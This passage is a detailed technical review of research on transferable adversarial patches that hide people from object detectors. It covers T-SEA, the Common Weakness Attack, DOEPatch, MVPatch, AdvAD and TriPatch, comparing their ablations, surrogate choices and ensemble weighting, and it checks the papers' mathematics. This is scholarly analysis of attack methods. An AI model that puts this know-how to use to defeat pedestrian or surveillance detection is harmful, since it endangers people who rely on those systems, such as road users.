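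The first row, however, is probably mislabelled. The enhanced baseline is supposed to be AdvPatch with a better learning-rate schedule and a different patch size during training, yet its two scores match those of the original AdvPatch in the main results to the second decimal. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the two methods differ by about 20 points on held-out detectors. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* also supports this explanation, because its patch trained on YOLOv5 alone, apparently with the enhanced settings, brought YOLOv5 down to 7.98, not 13.39.

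The full method includes the new schedule and size, since its scores match the main results. If the rows for single steps include them too, those changes explain part of each step's gain, and a baseline with the same changes might have beaten some of the steps. If those rows leave them out, part of the final improvement from 32.54 to 19.59 comes from the schedule and size. The order of the three steps is more reliable than the size of their gains.

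### Better tuning of the old method

The results for YOLOv2 do separate the plain changes from the self-ensemble. AdvPatch lowers its learning rate when the loss stops falling. Huang and colleagues observed that a saddle point, a flat region that is not a minimum, could trigger this too early and leave the patch poorly optimised. They adjusted the rule so that the rate falls more steadily. They also shrank the patch during training from 0.2 to 0.15 of the length of the person's box, so that it would learn large patterns that survive rescaling. (In a figure caption they credit a larger training size instead, which contradicts the settings they list.)

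| Detector | AdvPatch | New schedule and size | Full T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 18.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 5.7 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 24.4 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 43.4 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| SSD | 41.3 | 23.8 | 20.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.3 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Mean of held-out detectors | 36.46 | 16.59 | 9.16 |

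The schedule and size account for 19.9 of the 27.3 points gained on held-out detectors, or 73%. They provide almost the whole gain on YOLOv5, but on Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector, the self-ensemble contributes more (13.4 points against 9.5). ShakeDrop may have played no part, because the standard YOLOv2 has no residual blocks for it to act on. If so, the self-ensemble here consisted of only augmentation and cutout.

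The choice of optimiser also affected transfer. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, Huang and colleagues replaced Adam, the optimiser used for the results above, with the basic iterative method, which moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient. This lowered AdvPatch's held-out mAP from 48.3 to 32.9, about as much as cutout did. Projected gradient descent, a closely related method, was no better than Adam on YOLOv5 itself, but its held-out mAP was ten points lower. With full T-SEA, all five optimisers they tried gave a held-out mAP between 15.4 and 19.6. A poor optimiser or schedule in the baseline can therefore make a new technique look far more effective than it is.

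Huang and colleagues compared T-SEA only with other patches trained on a single detector, so their results do not show that it can replace an ensemble of separate detectors.

### The choice of surrogate

The choice of surrogate affected the results as much as the choice of method. The table gives mean mAP on the seven held-out detectors for each surrogate. The last column comes from a rerun by Cao and colleagues, who used published patches where they could and retrained the others.

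| Surrogate | AdvPatch | T-SEA | T-SEA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 9.2 | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.8 | 10.9 | 66.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 24.6 |
| SSD | 51.6 | 19.3 | 64.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 53.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.9 | 42.4 | 57.7 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.8 | 47.9 | 59.6 |

In the original results, T-SEA improves on AdvPatch by 14 to 32 points, depending on the surrogate. The best and worst surrogates for T-SEA are 39 points apart. AdvPatch trained on Faster R-CNN transfers better than T-SEA trained on YOLOv3 or on either of the tiny models. Each average leaves out a different detector, but this has little effect, since the corresponding averages for a grey square differ by at most three points.

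A patch that works well against its surrogate may transfer poorly. T-SEA's patch for YOLOv3-tiny reduced that detector's score to 0.5, the lowest of all eight surrogate scores, but it was the least effective on average against held-out detectors.

The rerun gave weaker transfer for every surrogate, and Faster R-CNN fell from second place to last. YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, already in the top three, took the top two places. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained their own kind of patch on three detectors and tested each patch on five others. Faster R-CNN was the best surrogate of the three in that test. Its patch left the other detectors with an average score of 31, compared with about 53 for the patches from YOLOv2 and YOLOv5. A single published ranking is therefore weak evidence that one detector is a better surrogate than another.

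### Other images and newer detectors

Huang and colleagues also applied the patches trained on INRIA to 1,684 photographs of people from COCO and 559 images from surveillance cameras. The surrogate was YOLOv5.

| Test images | AdvPatch, surrogate | T-SEA, surrogate | AdvPatch, held-out | T-SEA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.4 | 1.4 | 48.3 | 19.6 |
| COCO | 45.8 | 37.3 | 52.5 | 38.9 |
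| Surveillance cameras | 38.1 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 19.9 |

T-SEA's advantage on held-out detectors was about 14 points on each of the new image sets, half of what it was on INRIA. The patch also lost most of its strength against YOLOv5, the surrogate. Switching from INRIA to COCO raised YOLOv5's score by 36 points, compared with 18 for switching from YOLOv5 to unseen detectors on INRIA. The 614 training images may be enough for a patch to work on similar photographs, but they don't prepare it for a different kind of scene. Huang and colleagues report no control patch for the two new sets, so the effect of simply covering the person may be different there.

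Later reruns cast doubt on whether T-SEA is better than AdvPatch outside INRIA. Cheng and colleagues tested patches trained on YOLOv2 against the same detector on COCO, where AdvPatch scored 38 and T-SEA 47 (lower scores mean a stronger attack). *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* used YOLOv5 as the surrogate and averaged results over YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. AdvPatch was again stronger, by a smaller margin, scoring 32.1 to T-SEA's 34.2 on COCO and 24.5 to 27.2 on Pascal VOC.

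Cao and colleagues found a large advantage for T-SEA instead. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the mean score of the seven held-out detectors across eight image sets other than INRIA was 84 for a random patch, 78 for AdvPatch and 50 for T-SEA. None of these papers explains the disagreement. One possible cause is how each obtained its AdvPatch, since training that patch with a better schedule would remove much of the gap.

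Seven of those eight sets are driving scenes, where pedestrians take up less of the picture. There, T-SEA's held-out average ranged only from 43 to 57 across the eight surrogates. SSD produced the strongest patch, though it was the second-worst surrogate on INRIA in the same rerun. The best surrogate can thus depend on the test images as well as the detectors.

T-SEA is also limited when the surrogate is a transformer. Huang and colleagues write that augmentation and cutout still work for transformer-based detectors but that ShakeDrop does not apply to them directly, and they leave a replacement to future work. They did not test a transformer as a target either, since none of their eight detectors was one. Cao and colleagues later did, and T-SEA's patch from YOLOv2 left the transformer RT-DETRv2 with a score of 50, compared with 55 for YOLO11 and 62 for YOLOv8. A patch made on a convolutional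 network can therefore affect a transformer about as much as it affects recent YOLO models, although there is no control score for these three detectors.

### Later masks for the patch

Cutout gave the largest gain in the ablation by Huang and colleagues, but it helped less in later experiments. The autonomous-driving method, AdvAD, includes cutout and trains one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Removing cutout raised mAP on SSD, the held-out detector, only from 32.1 to 33.1, and changed the scores on the two training detectors by even less. Training on two different detectors may already stop a patch from relying on one small region, in which case cutout would add little.

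Cheng and colleagues also use masks, because they found that covering a small part of an adversarial patch often makes the whole patch fail. They concluded that the patch's regions depend on one another. Their method divides the patch into a grid and randomly erases cells. During training, each cell's probability of erasure rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the grid shifts at random, and the cells get smaller. The erased cells show the person's clothing, so the patch never trains next to artificial grey blocks.

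To test this design, they replaced it with simpler masks from image-classifier training. The table gives average precision on YOLOv2, which was also the surrogate, under random changes in angle, brightness, contrast and noise. In the last column, a mask also hides 30% of the patch.

| Mask during training | Patch uncovered | 30% of patch hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None (AdvPatch) | 32.9 | 74.7 |
| Plain cutout | 39.3 | 61.1 |
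| Random erasing (varying size and shape) | 24.3 | 52.5 |
| Shifting grid | 20.1 | 45.9 |

Plain cutout weakened the uncovered patch and helped only when something hid part of it. But in the YOLOv5 ablation by Huang and colleagues, cutout halved the surrogate's score. The two groups used different surrogates and may have used different mask sizes and fill colours. These details seem to matter a lot, because random erasing is almost the same idea as plain cutout but did much better. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on held-out detectors.

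### New losses for one surrogate

Cao and colleagues kept all three of T-SEA's variations and changed the loss. For each image, they took the ten candidate boxes with the highest person scores. They multiplied each box's objectness by its person score and by its overlap with the largest person in the image, then minimised the highest of the ten products. They also padded half of the training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which kept each person the same size in pixels but made them a smaller part of the picture, as in a driving scene.

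This lowered the held-out average on the driving images from 52 to 37 with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, but by only two points with YOLOv4. The new patches also usually did better than T-SEA on a stricter measure, which requires that no box overlap the person.

TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combines three losses. One lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", and another lowers their overlap with the real person. The last is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. For pairs of the most confident boxes *i* and *j*, it averages

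log(1 + exp(IoUᵢⱼ − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

where IoUᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two boxes, cᵢ and cⱼ are their confidence scores, and τ is the overlap above which the detector deletes a duplicate.

This loss grows with the overlap between boxes, so minimising it pushes them apart and lets more of them survive suppression. The paper says the opposite, that the loss makes confident boxes more likely to delete one another. Suppression also spares the most confident box, so it cannot hide a person by itself. Extra boxes count as false detections and lower mAP, but the detector still detects the person. If the loss does help to hide people, it probably does so by also lowering the two confidence scores.

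In the ablation, removing any of the three losses weakened the attack. A test with four random seeds, which few patch papers include, gave similar results each time. Both experiments used only YOLOv5, so they do not show which loss improves transfer.

The comparison with T-SEA doesn't measure transfer either, because each patch is tested on the same surrogate it was trained on. T-SEA's scores in this comparison are also mostly much weaker than those Huang and colleagues reported. The table gives mAP on INRIA.

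| Surrogate and test detector | TriPatch | T-SEA, as rerun for TriPatch | T-SEA, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 4.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 31.2 | 3.1 |

TriPatch beats the rerun of T-SEA on all six detectors, but it beats T-SEA's original scores only on YOLOv2. The original scores make TriPatch's lead doubtful, but they do not prove that T-SEA is better, because T-SEA's patches were originally trained for 1,000 epochs and TriPatch's for 25, and the image sizes also differ.

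TriPatch reports transfer results for eight detectors, but its table and text conflict on how to read them. The table's labels put the test detectors in the rows and the surrogates in the columns, while the text describes the reverse. If the labels are right, a patch trained on YOLOv2 leaves the seven unseen detectors at 0.4 on average, and one trained on Faster R-CNN leaves them at 36. If the text is right, the averages for all eight surrogates lie between 13 and 19. The text's version is more plausible, because the labels would mean that the YOLOv2 patch works better on six of the seven unseen detectors than on YOLOv2 itself. Read that way, the YOLOv5 patch averages 18.7 on unseen detectors, compared with 19.6 for the same surrogate in T-SEA's original results, which cover a partly different set of detectors.

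## Better ways to combine surrogate models than averaging (2023 onward)

T-SEA gets all its variety from one detector. Other researchers used several surrogates and changed how the optimiser combines them. The largest reported gain comes from the Common Weakness Attack, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They trained patches on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 together. Their method reduced the average mAP of six held-out detectors to 12, compared with 37 when they averaged the two losses.

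### Averaging losses or logits

An ensemble can average at two different points. A loss ensemble computes each model's loss and averages the losses. A logit ensemble first averages the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and computes a single loss from the result:

loss ensemble: (1/n) · Σ L( fᵢ(x), y )

logit ensemble: L( (1/n) · Σ fᵢ(x), y )

where fᵢ(x) stands for model *i*'s logits, *y* for the true class and *n* for the number of models.

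Averaging losses and averaging logits give each model a different amount of influence. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker minimises the log-probability of the true one. On model A the true class leads by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. On model B it trails by 4, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the lead is one minus the probability, or 0.018 for A and 0.982 for B. A loss ensemble therefore gives model B about 55 times as much weight as model A, even though the attack has already succeeded on B. A logit ensemble averages the two leads to zero and weights both models equally.

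However, this depends on the loss. The squared loss that Wu and colleagues used for detectors has no gradient for boxes well below the threshold, so a detector stops contributing to the gradient once the patch has fooled it.

Chen and colleagues average logits in their classifier experiments, where they found this worked better. For patches, they average losses. Detectors differ in the number and position of their candidate boxes, so there is usually no natural way to pair up their scores.

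### Two goals from a second-order expansion

The Common Weakness Attack starts from the loss on a model drawn at random. Let *p* be the patch and Lᵢ the loss on model *i*, which is low when the attack succeeds. Let qᵢ be the local minimum of Lᵢ closest to *p*, and Hᵢ the matrix of second derivatives at that minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the expansion has no linear term:

Lᵢ(p) ≈ Lᵢ(qᵢ) + ½ · (p − qᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (p − qᵢ)

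The first term is the loss at the minimum itself. Chen and colleagues leave it alone, citing research on neural networks in which local minima were nearly as good as the global one. The second term is the penalty for missing the minimum, and it grows with the distance and with the curvature of the loss. They bound its average over models:

E[ (p − qᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (p − qᵢ) ] ≤ E[ ‖Hᵢ‖ ] · E[ ‖p − qᵢ‖² ]

A good patch should therefore lie close to each model's own minimum, in a region where each model's loss is flat. The paper calls a point with both properties a common weakness.

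The attack pursues flatness with a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from network training. It first makes the patch slightly worse by moving every pixel a distance *r* in the direction that raises the average loss. Only then does it compute the gradients for improving the patch. The loss at the worsened patch is approximately

L(p) + r · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Lowering this quantity lowers the loss and also shrinks the gradient, which leads towards regions where small pixel changes matter little.

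From the worsened patch, the attack visits the models one at a time. It takes a small step against the first model, computes the second model's gradient at the new position, takes a step against that model, and so on. It divides each gradient by its length, so that no model dominates merely because its gradient is larger. After the last model it goes back to the original patch and moves it in the direction of the end point pₙ:

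p ← p + α (pₙ − p)

This has the same form as a Reptile update, except that every inner step uses a different model, whereas Reptile takes all its inner steps on one task. For patches, the Adam optimiser converts the difference pₙ − p into the change applied to the patch.

Two models are enough to show why the sequence should align gradients. Leave out the division by length and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients at the starting point, with inner step size β. After the first step, the second model's gradient is about g₂ − βH₂g₁, so the total movement is

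p₂ − p ≈ −β (g₁ + g₂) + β² H₂g₁

If the order is random, the last term is β²H₁g₂ half the time, so its average is (β²/2) · (H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is β²/2 times the gradient of the product g₁ · g₂. The sequence therefore lowers both losses and, more weakly, raises this product. The rehearsed attack of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also favours a larger product. With each gradient divided by its length, the sequence raises approximately the cosine similarity instead of the product. This argument requires a random order, but the published pseudocode uses a fixed one, which would give only one of the two terms.

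### Testing the assumptions

The theorem for the first bound assumes zero covariance between a model's curvature and its distance from the patch, though strictly the bound needs this for the squared distance. Without this assumption, the bound can fail even in one dimension. Suppose one model has curvature 4 and another has curvature 1, and the patch is at distance 1 from one model's minimum and 3 from the other's. The right-hand side of the bound is 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 whichever model is closer. The left-hand side is (4 × 1 + 1 × 9)/2 = 6.5 if the sharper model is closer, so the bound holds, but it is (4 × 9 + 1 × 1)/2 = 18.5 if the sharper model is farther away, so the bound fails.

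Chen and colleagues assume that the curvature of a model's loss is uncorrelated with the patch's distance from the nearest minimum. They justify this only by the intuition that curvature describes the shape of the loss and distance describes its position. On the surrogates, the error is probably harmless. Optimisation moves the patch more strongly towards the minimum of a sharply curved loss, so the patch should end up closer to the minima of the sharper surrogates. Held-out models don't influence the optimisation, so the covariance there could be positive or negative. Chen and colleagues located the nearest minima of several held-out classifiers for a plot, so they could have checked the assumption directly by estimating the curvature at those points.

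Differences in loss scale cause another problem for detectors. Cai and colleagues found that one detector's loss was 60 times as large as another's. This difference may make the curvature of the larger loss look 60 times as large, even if its minimum is no harder to reach.

To turn closeness into something the attack can optimise, Chen and colleagues use a second bound:

(1/n) · Σ ‖p − qᵢ‖² ≤ −(2M/n) · Σ gᵢ · gⱼ

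The right-hand sum runs over all pairs of models, and M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖². This bound conflicts with the goal of reducing curvature, because M grows as the curvature shrinks. In one dimension, halving the curvature quadruples M.

The second bound also holds only at a minimum of the average loss, where the models' gradients add up to zero. With two surrogates, as in the patch experiment, the gradients are then opposite and their cosine similarity is −1, unless both are zero. The product g₁ · g₂ can still rise as the gradients shrink, but the cosine similarity, which the algorithm is designed to raise, stays at −1. Aligning the gradients' directions can therefore help only before the optimization reaches such a minimum.

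By a further theorem, if the surrogates' minima lie close together, those of unseen models probably do too. It treats all the minima as draws from one normal distribution, although Yao and colleagues stress that surrogates are not independent draws. The theorem is also of little use for small ensembles. As stated, with two surrogates, one solution's squared spread must be at least 161 times another's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With six, a factor of about 5 is enough.

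The bounds are a good source of ideas for an attack, then, but they don't establish that it will transfer.

### Alignment or equal influence?

Chen and colleagues tested the two steps separately only on image classifiers, using faint perturbations. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks. The table shows their results without momentum, averaged over two groups of held-out networks.

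| Attack | 16 ordinary networks | 8 adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit ensemble | 70% | 30% |
| Sharpness step only | 84% | 36% |
| Sequential step only | 90% | 74% |
| Both steps | 85% | 77% |

The sequential step produced nearly all the improvement on adversarially trained networks. On ordinary networks, adding the sharpness step to the sequential step weakened the attack.

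Yet the sequential step both aligns the gradients and gives them equal length. Adversarially trained networks tend to react less to small pixel changes, so the gradients of four ordinary ResNets can easily outweigh theirs in an average. Equal lengths would fix this even if the attack computed all the gradients at the same point and added them up.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With only the four ResNets as surrogates, a momentum attack succeeded 35% of the time on the eight adversarially trained networks, and its Common Weakness version succeeded 37% of the time. Adding the two robust surrogates raised the momentum attack's success rate only to 37%, while the Common Weakness Attack reached 77% even without momentum. The Common Weakness Attack had a large advantage only when the ensemble contained useful models that averaging had neglected.

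With the ResNets alone, the method could reduce transfer. When Chen and colleagues added it to SSA, a stronger attack that varies images in the frequency domain, success fell from 81% to 72% on the transformer ViT-B/16, from 84% to 81% on Swin-S and from 87% to 79% on MaxViT-T. They still conclude that the method generalises well from less diverse surrogates.

Measured alignment also changed little. The average cosine similarity between surrogates' gradients rose from 0.185 to 0.193, and between the gradients of surrogates and held-out models from 0.024 to 0.032. These changes seem too small to explain a 40-percentage-point rise, although small changes at every step could add up. Chen and colleagues don't report a control attack that averages gradients of equal length, which would show how much alignment contributes.

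The full attack needs twice as many gradients as a plain ensemble, because it computes one per model for the sharpness step and another for the sequence. In the reported timings, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the plain ensemble. The extra computation does not explain the gain on classifiers, since the attack still did better with half as many iterations.

### Six detectors outside the training set

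For patches, Chen and colleagues followed the improved baseline settings of Huang and colleagues, including the image size, learning rate and method of pasting the patch. They report an average mAP of 9.85 for the Common Weakness Attack across eight detectors, including the two surrogates. The table excludes the surrogates. Its rows for the grey square and T-SEA come from Huang and colleagues.

| Training | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mean |
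|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 67.8 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| YOLOv3 alone | 54.6 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 30.5 | 33.3 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 41.1 |
| Both, average loss | 25.8 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| T-SEA on YOLOv5 alone | 11.6 | 10.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 30.8 | 20.1 |
| Both, Common Weakness | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 12.4 |

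When the losses were averaged, adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv5 improved the held-out average by only 3.7 points over YOLOv5 alone. Random variation within YOLOv5, as in T-SEA, improved it by 21 points. A second surrogate therefore seems to add little to the better of the two if the optimiser only averages their losses. An attacker who started with YOLOv3 would gain about 17 points by adding YOLOv5, but about 14 by switching to YOLOv5 alone.

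The T-SEA comparison needs caution because the runs come from two papers. Huang and colleagues' scores for a YOLOv5 patch without the self-ensemble average 47.1 on these six detectors, six points worse than in the later paper. That difference is larger than the gain from the second surrogate. Their scores probably come from the original AdvPatch settings, which would explain at least part of the difference. Still, such differences alone are unlikely to explain T-SEA's 17-point lead over the averaged pair. That lead also counts against Chen and colleagues' remark that variants of one model are usually less effective surrogates than separate models.

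Chen and colleagues blame the weak result of averaging on YOLOv5, which they consider easier to fool. The averaged patch looked like the YOLOv5 patch, and they suggest that it relied almost entirely on that detector, but their scores on the two surrogates don't fit this explanation.

| Training | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 12.4 | 69.2 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Both, average loss | 8.1 | 19.2 |
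| Both, Common Weakness | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The averaged patch scored 8 on YOLOv3 and 19 on YOLOv5, whereas a patch that relied on YOLOv5 should score about 34 and 8. It also beat the YOLOv3 patch on YOLOv3, so averaging cannot have weakened the attack on that detector, though it may have weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

The Common Weakness patch beat both single-detector patches on their own surrogates by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it also transfers better between photographs. It could equally mean that the other patches were poorly optimised, since T-SEA's score of 1.4 on YOLOv5 shows that much stronger patches existed for that detector. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the optimiser shifted AdvPatch's held-out score by 15 points. The Common Weakness Attack changes both the optimiser's steps and the way models are combined, and no patch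 experiment tests the sharpness step, the sequential updates and the equal gradient lengths separately. Part of its 25-point gain over averaging may therefore come from something other than a shared weakness.

The Common Weakness patch has a smaller lead over T-SEA's YOLOv5 patch on unrelated architectures. It averages 8.6 against T-SEA's 18.1 on the four held-out YOLO models, and 20.0 against 24.0 on Faster R-CNN and SSD.

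Changing the surrogate can also matter more than improving how two are combined. On the five detectors held out both for this pair and for patches trained on YOLOv2, the averaged patch scored 39.7, while the improved baseline trained on YOLOv2 alone scored 18.2 (lower is better). T-SEA on YOLOv2 scored 10.6, compared with 13.6 for the Common Weakness Attack, but its lead is uncertain because Cao and colleagues later got much weaker transfer from T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch.

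Chen and colleagues also trained a patch on all eight detectors and reached an average of 4.69, which they reported as 4.26 points lower than the plain loss ensemble. This result measures only white-box strength because no detector was held out for testing. They did not add T-SEA's random variations to their own attack, so it is unclear how much combining the two approaches would help.

### DOEPatch: more weight for the harder detector

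Another approach keeps the weighted sum of losses but adjusts the weights during training. DOEPatch, by Tan and colleagues, gives more weight to the detector with the highest loss, using the min-max scheme that Xu and colleagues had applied to T-shirts. The penalty on unequal weights is weak (γ = 0.1), so with two detectors, solving for the weights exactly would give all the weight to the one with the higher loss as soon as their losses differed by 0.1. A limit on the size of each weight update makes the shift more gradual.

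For each detector, Tan and colleagues add up the confidence scores of all boxes that score above 0.4. Their printed formula replaces lower scores with 0.4 instead of dropping them, so YOLOv2's 845 boxes would contribute at least 338 to the loss, however well the patch worked. This constant does not affect the patch's gradient, but it would shift the ensemble weights towards whichever detector has the most boxes.

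Tan and colleagues trained patches with the same loss on one, two and three detectors. The table gives the average precision for "person" on two held-out models.

| Surrogates | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 91.7 | 83.4 |
| YOLOv2 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 86.6 | 78.2 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.1 | 72.0 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 74.2 | 73.5 |
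| All three | 70.9 | 75.0 |

Patches trained on either pair of detectors transferred better than patches trained on one member of the pair alone. The gain was largest for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which were poor surrogates separately. But the patch trained on all three detectors was weaker than the YOLOv2 patch on both held-out models, with a 21-point gap on YOLOv4. Wu and colleagues had seen the same problem with unweighted sums, so learned weights did not prevent a useful surrogate from losing its influence.

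The pair of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN also provides a direct test against fixed weights, with YOLOv2 as a third detector. (The paper doesn't label the weights, but the scores show which detector each belongs to.)

| Weight on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 78.4 |
| 0.80 | 82.7 | 47.8 | 76.2 |
| 0.85 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 78.0 |
| 0.90 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
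| 0.95 | 40.3 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| Min-max | 45.1 | 47.1 | 59.6 |

With equal weights, the patch barely affected YOLOv3, which scores 86 with random noise. Only a weight of 0.95 reversed the imbalance. No fixed weight produced a patch that worked well on both detectors, but min-max did, and its patch was also ten points stronger on YOLOv2 than the one from the best fixed weight. These results are better evidence than the T-shirt experiment, which tested only the surrogates.

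However, YOLOv2 may not have been fully held out. Tan and colleagues chose the speed of the weight updates by testing this same pair, and they write that the chosen value worked well on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. Unless "YOLOv2" is a slip for Faster R-CNN, they used results on YOLOv2 to tune the method. They also did not try the simpler remedy of rescaling the losses before averaging, as Cai and colleagues had. For the pair of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the choice between min-max and averaging mattered much less. Min-max scored 60.9 on the held-out Faster R-CNN, and averaging scored 62.4.

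Printed on T-shirts, the patch trained on the two YOLO detectors fooled YOLOv2 in 57% of 160 photographs, the held-out YOLOv4 in 31%, and the held-out Faster R-CNN in 16%. The patch trained on three detectors fooled YOLOv4 in 22% and Faster R-CNN in 7%. Tan and colleagues report no success rate for an ordinary patterned shirt.

### MVPatch: the average against the maximum

In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained patches on five detectors without learning any weights. They compared minimising the average of the detectors' confidence scores with minimising only the highest score, which is min-max without a penalty on unequal weights. The patches also had to resemble a chosen picture.

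| Loss | Five YOLO surrogates | Faster R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 35.7 |
| Highest score | 47.7 | 49.4 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

The last three detectors were held out, and averaging was better on all of them. (In the table's row for the highest score, two detectors have the same value and the printed mean doesn't match the entries, so one of these scores is probably wrong.) Minimising the maximum did worse even on its own objective, with a worst surrogate score of 56.5, compared with 31.4 for averaging. The likely cause is poor optimisation, because the gradient at each step comes from only one of the five surrogates, and which one it comes from keeps changing.

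Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for averaging. By their formula, the variance of the average of M detectors' outputs is (σ²/M) · (1 + 2ρ), where σ² is the variance of one detector's output and ρ the correlation between two detectors. This is correct only for M = 3. The general formula is

(σ²/M) · (1 + (M − 1) · ρ)

For five identical detectors (ρ = 1), the published formula gives a variance of 0.6σ². The correct value is σ², since five copies of one detector add no information. As the number of surrogates M grows, the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so adding more helps less and less unless they differ.

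The five surrogates in MVPatch all belong to the YOLO family. With the picture constraint, the patch trained on all five averaged 44 on the three held-out detectors, against 50 for the patch trained on YOLOv4, the best single surrogate. The unaltered picture scored 67.5, and the patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny alone did no better. Without the constraint, the ensemble patch scored 35 on Faster R-CNN and 49 on SSD. Chen and colleagues' patch, trained on an averaged pair of surrogates, scored 34 and 35 on the same detectors. The three additional YOLO surrogates therefore brought no visible benefit, although the two patches also differ in other ways.

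Yao and colleagues recommend using varied surrogate models, and simpler ones when the attack overfits. They warn that these aims can conflict, because a set of simple models may be less diverse.

### AdvAD: less weight for the harder detector

AdvAD, the method of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), also updates its weights during training, but in the opposite direction to min-max. Its ensemble loss is

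L = Σ αₘ Lₘ

where Lₘ is the loss on detector *m* and αₘ its weight. Each update subtracts a small multiple η of the derivative of L with respect to αₘ, and then rescales the weights. That derivative is simply Lₘ, so the update is

αₘ ← αₘ − η Lₘ

The detector with the largest loss therefore loses the most weight. Suppose two detectors each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.8 and 0.4, and η = 0.1. The weights fall to 0.42 and 0.46, which become 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. A min-max step of the same size would instead add 0.08 and 0.04, giving 0.52 and 0.48 after rescaling.

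AdvAD's rule is meant to keep models with large losses from dominating, which makes sense if a large loss only reflects a different scale. But if the loss is large because a detector is hard to fool, the rule reduces the weight of the detector that needs more effort. The rule can also reinforce itself, because the favoured detector's loss falls further and its weight then rises again. If the losses in the example stayed at 0.8 and 0.4, repeated updates would drive the first detector's weight to zero.

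In practice the rule barely strengthened the attack. Removing the dynamic weights raised mAP on COCO by 0.3 for YOLOv5 and 0.4 for Faster R-CNN, the two surrogates, and by 0.1 for the held-out SSD. Removing the classification loss improved the attack on SSD by 1.8 points, so that loss reduced transfer by more than the weights increased it.

AdvAD transferred better than its rivals overall. On COCO, SSD scored 32.1 with AdvAD's patch, compared with 56.9 with a grey square and 37.5 with AdvPatch trained on YOLOv5 alone. The corresponding scores on Pascal VOC were 26.3, 49.3 and 28.8. AdvAD's gains over AdvPatch may well come from its second surrogate, but the two methods also use different losses.

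Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, who developed AdvAD, also tried other combinations of surrogates. Asterisks mark the detectors used in training.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1* | 33.9 | 21.0* |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3* | 29.0* |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6* | 29.3* | 32.1 |
| All three | 22.9* | 29.4* | 30.7* |

The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD was stronger against YOLOv5 than the one trained on YOLOv5 itself and SSD. Adding SSD as a third surrogate lowered SSD's score by only 1.4 points, although a patch trained on SSD and YOLOv5 lowered it to 21. SSD evidently had little influence in the larger ensemble, possibly because the rule reduced its weight, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how the weights changed.

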